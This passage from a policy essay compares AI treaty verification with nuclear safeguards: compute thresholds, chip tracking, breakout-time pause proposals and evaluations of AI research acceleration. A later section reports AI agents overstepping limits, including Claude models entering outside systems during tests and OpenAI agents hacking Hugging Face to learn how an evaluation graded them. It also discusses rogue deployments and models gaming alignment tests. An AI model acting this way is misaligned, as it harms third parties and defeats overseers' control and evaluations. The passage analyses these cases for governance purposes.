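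On the other hand, very few firms can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the computing centre, and as a last resort governments could halt production.

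The IAEA had a similar advantage in its early years, when nuclear materials were scarce and confined to a few countries. Chip production may stay concentrated for longer, since new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. But Barnett warns that chips already sold would be much harder for inspectors to trace, and the number of these chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that this growth would continue even during an agreed pause in AI development, which would shorten the response window.

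### What nuclear verification suggests

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and fairly optimistic assessment of whether inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker predecessors had failed, most notably the IAEA's earlier system, which repeatedly missed secret plants.

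Baker considered rules for training models on large numbers of specialised chips, with verification devices built into the chips. He looked at the main objections governments were likely to raise:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and governments would fear that inspectors might expose their data and software. But nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.
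- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** Governments could begin with a limited system and strengthen it later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

Baker concluded that "with certain preparations" these difficulties would be no worse than those that governments had overcome in the nuclear case. The preparations are substantial, since engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing private data, and governments would have to set up an incomplete first system with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. He also acknowledged that governments were less willing to make such efforts for AI, because they gave it a lower priority than nuclear security.

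Baker's conclusion is about whether inspectors could check compliance with a rule on training, not whether the rule would keep covering dangerous models. He noted that any compute threshold should change as training became more efficient. He wrote before reasoning models made computation during use so important.

His advice to start small has another weakness when applied to AI. In *Case Study*, von Knebel describes the history of IAEA safeguards as a series of failures that led to stronger measures. The IAEA could tighten its rules after discovering Iraq's programme because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. If the first failure of an AI treaty were a dangerous model that people had already copied, stronger inspections would come too late to contain it.

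Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) examine how lowering the threshold affects verification. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding facilities that inspectors don't know about. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a policy stops being effective.

Scher and Thiergart expect the search for unknown facilities to fail before the monitoring of known chips does. Inspectors can monitor known chips however low the threshold is, though at a higher cost, and can track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most unknown sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s or more, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. In Scher and Thiergart's example, two years of progress at the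 old rate of threefold a year would cut the number of chips needed for a training run from 10,000, which inspectors could mostly detect, to 1,000, which they might miss.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's advanced AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners. They could place only 15% of all the chips in particular data centres.

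These figures come from public sources, and the search for locations covered only large sites, so a treaty that required owners to declare their chips should account for considerably more of them. Even so, inspectors would start with hundreds of thousands or millions of chips that had no known owner. IAEA inspectors have also had to look for undeclared material, but they had decades of state records to work from.

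The figure of 10,000 H100s is tentative because it comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal obstacles, rivals' need to check each other's enforcement, and how governments would respond after finding a violation. Their ranking of difficulty is more convincing than the exact number, because inspectors can check known chips even when the threshold is very low.

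### Which of the IAEA's lessons apply

Provisional numbers tend to become permanent, as the IAEA's did. This is a bigger problem for compute, because a FLOP threshold can go badly out of date within a year or two. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators and expert groups review thresholds regularly.

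Reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its threshold should rise as more models pass it, but if the law is meant to prevent a particular danger, the threshold should fall as that danger takes less compute to create. The IAEA never faced this choice because its values always referred to one explosive device.

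Measurement error matters less for compute than for nuclear material. At large nuclear plants, it can hide the loss of a significant quantity, so better instruments would make safeguards noticeably stronger. Chips are separate items that inspectors can count, like fuel assemblies. Estimating how much computation the chips have done is harder, but the 30% error that the EU allows is small compared with the change in the amount of computation required, which may fall tenfold in a year.

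Activity can be split into amounts below a threshold in AI too, a problem the IAEA faces with small losses at many plants. Kilograms of plutonium always add up, whereas two half-sized training runs normally produce two weaker models. Computation adds up only if it goes into the same model, either because computing centres in different places train it together or because one developer continues another's work.

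Barnett considers training one model across small, permitted computing centres one of the main threats to a compute limit. An AI rule would therefore have to track the model across sites and owners, as the EU partly does by counting later fine-tuning. Inspectors can't do this by checking each centre separately.

A smaller significant quantity would require more nuclear inspections, and a lower compute threshold would also add to inspectors' work by covering more developers and smaller sites. But below Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point, extra inspectors might still fail to find those sites.

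A lower compute threshold also couldn't undo past training, whereas the IAEA could reduce its significant quantity for plutonium and apply the new value to existing stocks immediately. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and co-authors propose, so their treaty would restrict further training of those models but otherwise allow their continued use. The longer governments wait to lower a limit, the more models will already have been trained above it.

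## Estimating how quickly a dangerous AI capability could be reached

AI capability latency is the time a given actor would take to reach a specified dangerous capability. A FLOP count doesn't measure this, so governments would need to estimate it. Some people who want to pause AI development would like to design a treaty around this latency, much as negotiators used breakout time in the Iran deal.

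### What an estimate has to specify

Estimates of Iran's breakout time rested on different assumptions, but nearly all described the same event. The Iranian government would start with its declared uranium and centrifuges, operate openly, and finish when it had one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. An estimate of how quickly a dangerous AI capability could be reached must also specify a starting point, an end point, an actor, its resources and how secretly it works, but people disagree about all five.

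An estimate could start from a model that anyone can download, one that a spy has stolen, or one that a company has built but not released. The choice matters because companies have unreleased models that are more powerful than their public ones, and run them with far more compute than customers can afford. The commentator Peter Wildeford makes this point in a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

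The end point is harder to agree on. People who worry about dangerous AI may have in mind a model that could help an amateur carry out a biological attack, one that could take control from humans, or one that could do AI research without human help. Developers might reach these capabilities years apart, so a single time estimate for "dangerous AI" would have no clear meaning.

The time needed also depends heavily on the actor and its resources. A leading company could move much faster than a small group with a few hundred chips. A government working in secret could use only the chips it managed to hide, which would slow it down, but other governments would probably learn of the project later. A secret project may therefore take longer and still leave them less time to respond, as with sneak-out in the nuclear case.

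### A pause designed around breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an essay on an online forum proposed an AI pause modelled on the Iran deal. Negotiators would cap permitted AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. The two dangerous capabilities considered were recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, and the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack.

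The main reason for this design is that AI speeds up AI research. The author expects the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability to take less time than the fifth before it, because researchers will have better models to help them. A harmless model could therefore still be too close to the dangerous capability, since a team that broke the rules might reach it before anyone noticed.

The author wants governments to have at least one year to react, but sets the target at two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong. If the actual time turned out to be a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years would still leave governments one year, while an estimate of one year would leave them four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

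Negotiators could get the same latency by permitting a stronger model and fewer chips, or a weaker model and more chips, much as the Iran negotiators traded limits on centrifuges against limits on uranium. The authority running the pause could also tighten either limit later. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, it could order developers to delete their best models and go back to the previous generation. If somebody released a powerful model for anyone to download, deletion would no longer help, so the authority would reduce the number of chips any one owner could hold.

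The author thinks chips are easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, because their production depends on fewer suppliers. Centrifuge parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, while ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines and relies on a single maker of optics.

The essay also concedes two differences that make AI harder to control. The world already has a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips, whereas the Iran deal applied to a country that had not yet built a bomb. And progress in AI speeds up further progress, while a stock of enriched uranium does not help a state enrich more. The essay overstates this second difference, because most of the effort of enrichment comes early, so Iran's remaining work also shrank quickly towards the end. But a better AI model can make researchers faster, whereas enriched uranium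 doesn't make centrifuges spin faster.

The proposal's main weakness is that the author gives no method for estimating latency and relies on instinct when suggesting which existing models to delete. The author believes that recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace. A team breaking a pause would have fewer chips than the leading companies and would be slower, but nobody knows by how much. To be confident of a latency of two to three years, governments might have to undo progress companies have already made, which the companies would resist much more than a freeze.

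Deleting models also doesn't stop anyone from starting with the best model already available to download, and inspectors can't prove that no copies of a deleted model survive. The rule on new methods could also backfire, because researchers who found a more efficient way to train models would have a strong reason to hide it.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects more broadly to borrowing from arms control. It accepts declared thresholds and crisis channels as a model for governing AI, but doubts that they can be enforced when neither Washington nor Beijing could confirm that the other had stopped. This objection is fair for small hidden projects but less convincing for very large training sites, which inspectors are more likely to find.

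### How a pause could shorten the warning

Even if two countries keep to a pause, each may have less and less time to respond to cheating. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how this could happen with a model in which two countries stop improving their best AI for 36 months. Gan uses a different end point from the forum proposal, asking how soon the country that is behind, the follower, could secretly pass the leader's frozen level, whether or not that level is dangerous.

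The inputs are assumed for a scenario rather than measured. Some come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, and others are Gan's own. The follower starts six months behind. Compute doubles every six months, including during the pause, so it quadruples every year. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

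The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research went at a constant speed, the time it needed to catch a halted leader would be:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

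Here G is the gap in capability when the leader halts, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing the catch-up time by the leader's original lead, in months, gives:

T / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When u is about 3.9, this ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader halts. Diffusion then accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the 12 months from the scenario and worked out how much diffusion it implied, so the figure is an assumption, not a finding.

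The finding is that the 12 months shrink. While both countries comply, the gap between their models stays the same, but the follower has more chips every month. The later it starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement to each country, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
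| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

To stay ahead, the leader has to detect the secret project and restart its own before the catch-up time runs out. The response window is the part of the catch-up time left after detection. Suppose the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later. The inspectors would have met a one-year detection target, which looked adequate when the pause began, but the follower would have passed the leader after 8.61 months of cheating, leaving no response window.

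### When the agreement stops being worth its cost

Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and undetected cheating at 3.2. If m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect cheating while it was going on, and w is the catch-up time, deterrence requires:

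m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

A shorter catch-up time therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring lowers its payoff by 27 for each unit of m, the number of detections a month. Neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 detections a month. That much monitoring can deter cheating only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, which holds until month 18.9. After that, both countries would be better off racing than accepting enough monitoring to deter cheating.

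If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain supportable through month 31.8. Beyond that date, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to cooperate. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would remain supportable only through month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

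Month 18.9 is not a reliable forecast, because Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the result changes greatly with the assumed danger. Under the scenario's own risks, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. In a lower-risk version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds only until month 0.1, because the countries gain less from cooperating.

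The standard of deterrence is also low, since the minimum monitoring would have only about a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk under Gan's assumptions, but a government that feared human extinction would hardly accept a 68% chance that a secret project succeeded. On the other hand, Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which it might not be. In the example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

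More evenly matched rivals would have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The fall in catch-up time is better supported than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of compute and not from the values Gan assigns to each outcome. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. The equations imply that the catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing. Gan takes the growth as given, but a treaty could try to limit it, which is a good argument for including chips in a pause, as the forum proposal does.

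### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers have measured one of the inputs, the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models (those anyone can download). The smaller this lag, the less governments gain by locking up or deleting the leading companies' models.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December, it put two of the best open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind, respectively.

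The lag between open-weight and closed models varies with the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

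The estimate also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail the leading models by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests, deliberately or not, which would make these models look closer to the leaders than they are.

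These lags measure how long developers took to match something that already existed, often by learning from the leaders' methods and outputs, so none of them is an estimate of AI capability latency. Reaching a capability that nobody has built could take much longer. The lag also differs from the catch-up time under a pause, which is twice as long in Gan's main example. Because researchers usually compare released models, the lags may understate the distance to the best model inside a company.

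### How fast the leading companies are moving

Estimates also depend on the pace of research at the leading companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining that pace at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

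The factor of two is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

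Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of progress probably requires a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

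1. AI progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.
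3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough figure is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra worries that this speed-up will compound and notes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, but such an extrapolation is a weak basis for a date. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, so a change of method can also speed up progress without starting a self-reinforcing process.

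METR's result supports the forum proposal's claim that starting from a more capable model shortens the time needed to reach a dangerous capability. But the result applies to a company that has its own unreleased models and the compute to run them. A group starting from an open-weight model would get less help, so analysts can't simply halve their estimate of how long it would take.

Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard it is to agree on an end point. Under its safety policy, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause of the speed-up. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a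 factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By contrast, inspectors can weigh plutonium and agree on whether a store holds a significant quantity, even if people disagree about whether that quantity is the right amount.

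### What AI estimates have in place of declared stocks

Before June 2025, analysts of Iran's programme could draw on verified information for several parts of their estimates. AI has only partial equivalents:

| What analysts of Iran had | Closest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uranium that inspectors had measured | Open-weight models that anyone can test | A verified list of unreleased models |
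| Declared centrifuges at known plants | Data on chip sales and large data centres | The owners and locations of many chips |
| Years of performance data on Iran's oldest centrifuge | Measured trends in AI progress | Agreement on the rate, and access to companies' evidence |
| One significant quantity as the end point | Companies' own capability thresholds | A common test that different evaluators would accept |

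An AI estimate today is therefore more like an estimate of Iran's breakout time after inspectors lost access than one from 2015. Governments could fill some of the gaps by requiring developers to declare their unreleased models to inspectors. METR's work at Anthropic suggests this is feasible, at least with a company that cooperates.

The end point would still be a problem because tests become less precise as models improve. METR often reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had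 few tasks left that could set an upper limit. An evaluator who underestimates a model for this reason will also overestimate how long someone starting from it would need to reach a dangerous capability.

### Giving a range instead of a single figure

Forecasters have published ranges for a related quantity, the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the forecasts that Gan cites, the medians run from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles, which forecasters were 90% confident the gap would not exceed, run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The medians alone would therefore make the forecasts seem more certain than they are. The forecasts also don't estimate how long a secret project with fewer chips would take.

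A useful range for AI capability latency would specify all five parts. It might cover a government with a certain number of hidden chips, starting from the best open-weight model and ending when its own model passes a named test of biological skills. Forecasters would then give the times by which they think the government would have a 10% and a 50% chance of success. They would need separate ranges for other actors and dangers, and would have to update them as models and training methods improved.

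Negotiators planning a pause should pay most attention to the 10% figure. If they planned around an accurate median, a violator would be faster than expected half the time. The forum proposal uses similar reasoning when it aims for up to three years to be confident of one.

A range would also make it easier for governments to quote whichever figure suited them, as they did with Iran. Negotiators could limit this by agreeing beforehand who produces the estimate, which point in the range counts, and how far the permitted level of AI or the number of chips must fall if the estimate drops below the agreed minimum.

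## What takes the place of intent when the subject is AI

Critics of breakout estimates point out that a state that can build a bomb may not intend to. Likewise, a company that can train a dangerous AI model may not want to hurt anyone. But the company's intentions matter less than a state's, because its customers have their own purposes and a model can cause harm that nobody wanted.

### Developers, users and the model itself

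A developer's purposes are the closest equivalent of a state's intentions, and outsiders can judge them similarly, by comparing what the developer says with what it does. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had no plans to let its Claude models design and build their successors without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible. Like Iran's pledge not to procure nuclear weapons, this statement is evidence of intent, and readers have to judge how credible it is.

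An AI company's intentions can differ from those of its users. A state that makes weapons material normally keeps it, but an AI company may sell access to its models to millions of people. Even if the company means well, some of those customers may want to steal passwords or make a poison.

Unlike uranium, an AI model has tendencies of its own. A tendency, or propensity, is how a model is likely to behave in a given situation, for example whether it deceives its users or gets around restrictions to finish a task. Researchers can study tendencies without settling whether a model wants anything. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) separates whether AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) would attempt harmful actions from what they are able to do. It rates known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

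A FLOP count doesn't show what a developer wants, what its users will do, or how a model tends to behave. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can behave very differently if their developers rewarded different behaviour. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that the risk of deception in future models may depend less on compute than on particular training techniques, which lawmakers will find hard to identify in advance.

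### Harm that nobody intended

Nuclear material can cause accidents, but it becomes a weapon only if people decide to build one and then do so. An AI agent can cause harm even when the people it works for want none.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

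In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions in these tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of a harmful tendency because the model was working from false information, though this did not lessen the effect on the organisations whose systems it entered.

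Anthropic also had trouble finding the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Even a developer with its own records can therefore take more than half a year to notice what a model did, which casts doubt on any response window that depends on outsiders noticing.

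Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a larger case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers treat such incidents mainly as failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists. The difference matters because better containment can prevent some of this harm even if nobody knows how to change the model's tendencies.

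Intent still matters for deliberate misuse, and a government building AI weapons is a different problem from a company with a badly contained test. But while good evidence that a state had no interest in a bomb would remove most of the worry about its enrichment plants, a regulator who learns that an AI developer means well still has reason to worry.

### When safety depends on limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, a commentary for security specialists).

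METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

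Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably limit any harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report, explains that the first claim matters because finding no bad behaviour is much stronger evidence that there is none when a model is unable to hide it.

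Growing capability therefore weakens the safety argument by removing the main reason for thinking that a model could not do great harm, and by making tests of whether it would do harm less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

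METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

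Evaluators are finding such limits harder to establish. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and had seen it prioritise poorly on an open-ended research task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

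Governments went through a similar change with Iran, depending more on intelligence about what its leaders had decided as its breakout time shrank. American agencies had at least studied the same leadership for almost two decades. AI evaluators get a new model every few months, and what they learned about the last one helps only as far as the new one resembles it.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

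Several AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, that the company says will prompt it to strengthen its safeguards or take other precautions. These thresholds are more closely tied to the danger than compute thresholds are, but the company has to test for the ability and usually judges the results itself.

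Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that the company introduced in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. Under an early 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but Anthropic already had the required safeguards in place. The first condition resembles the reasoning behind a one-year breakout time, because it requires a margin before the dangerous point.

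Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised the company for no longer committing to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company released one first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, was more favourable. It welcomed the greater transparency and said it was better to admit constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow. But it noted that the new reports still relied largely on Anthropic's own account, and warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

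On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its S-1, the filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based the decision on expected progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the later one concerned the expected course of the company's research.

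A single model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but the company did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. Anthropic had good reason to count expected progress as well as observed progress, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time test results show it. The company admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

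This resembles judging a state by what it could soon do, as Netanyahu did with his red line. Anthropic accepted the same reasoning about itself.

However, the consequences are very different. When Anthropic crosses its threshold, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, do more security research and publish progress reports. If the forecast is wrong, the company will have wasted some money. A forecast that justifies these precautions would still be a poor basis for a ban, let alone an attack.

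Outsiders also can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models. The company also has mixed incentives. As Yang observes, the disclosure helps it emphasise its technical lead but also warns investors that new safety constraints could slow its business.

### Regulating developers instead of models

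Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to shift the focus of regulation from individual models to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. For example, a law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Like Hooker, they think training compute is a poor guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold California had been considering. They also ask how a law should treat a new model whose efficient design came from an older, regulated model. Lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and the answers would soon go out of date.

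A rule that named dangerous abilities directly would also give developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring a developer under the law. Company capability thresholds have the same weakness, at least where crossing them is expensive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

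American regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise many banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI company supervised like a bank might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and report again before any decision likely to add serious risk. Regulators would then not need to define what counts as a "new" model.

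The proposal resembles the IAEA's state-level concept, under which analysts consider a country's nuclear activities together. By supervising the whole company, regulators would also learn more about its purposes and its models' tendencies than they can from a FLOP count, though not much about its users. The main difference is that the IAEA still inspects states with small nuclear programmes, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's law would leave out every developer below the spending threshold.

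They raise the most serious objection themselves. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a law for the biggest companies will miss many of the people who could do harm. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules then, which seems right, but their proposal would cover only part of the problem.

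Companies could also try to avoid the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Spending is still a proxy, and an efficient developer could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion. Its advantage is that companies' budgets change less abruptly than training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a mixed rule in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under supervision. California's SB 53 already does something like this for companies with large revenues.

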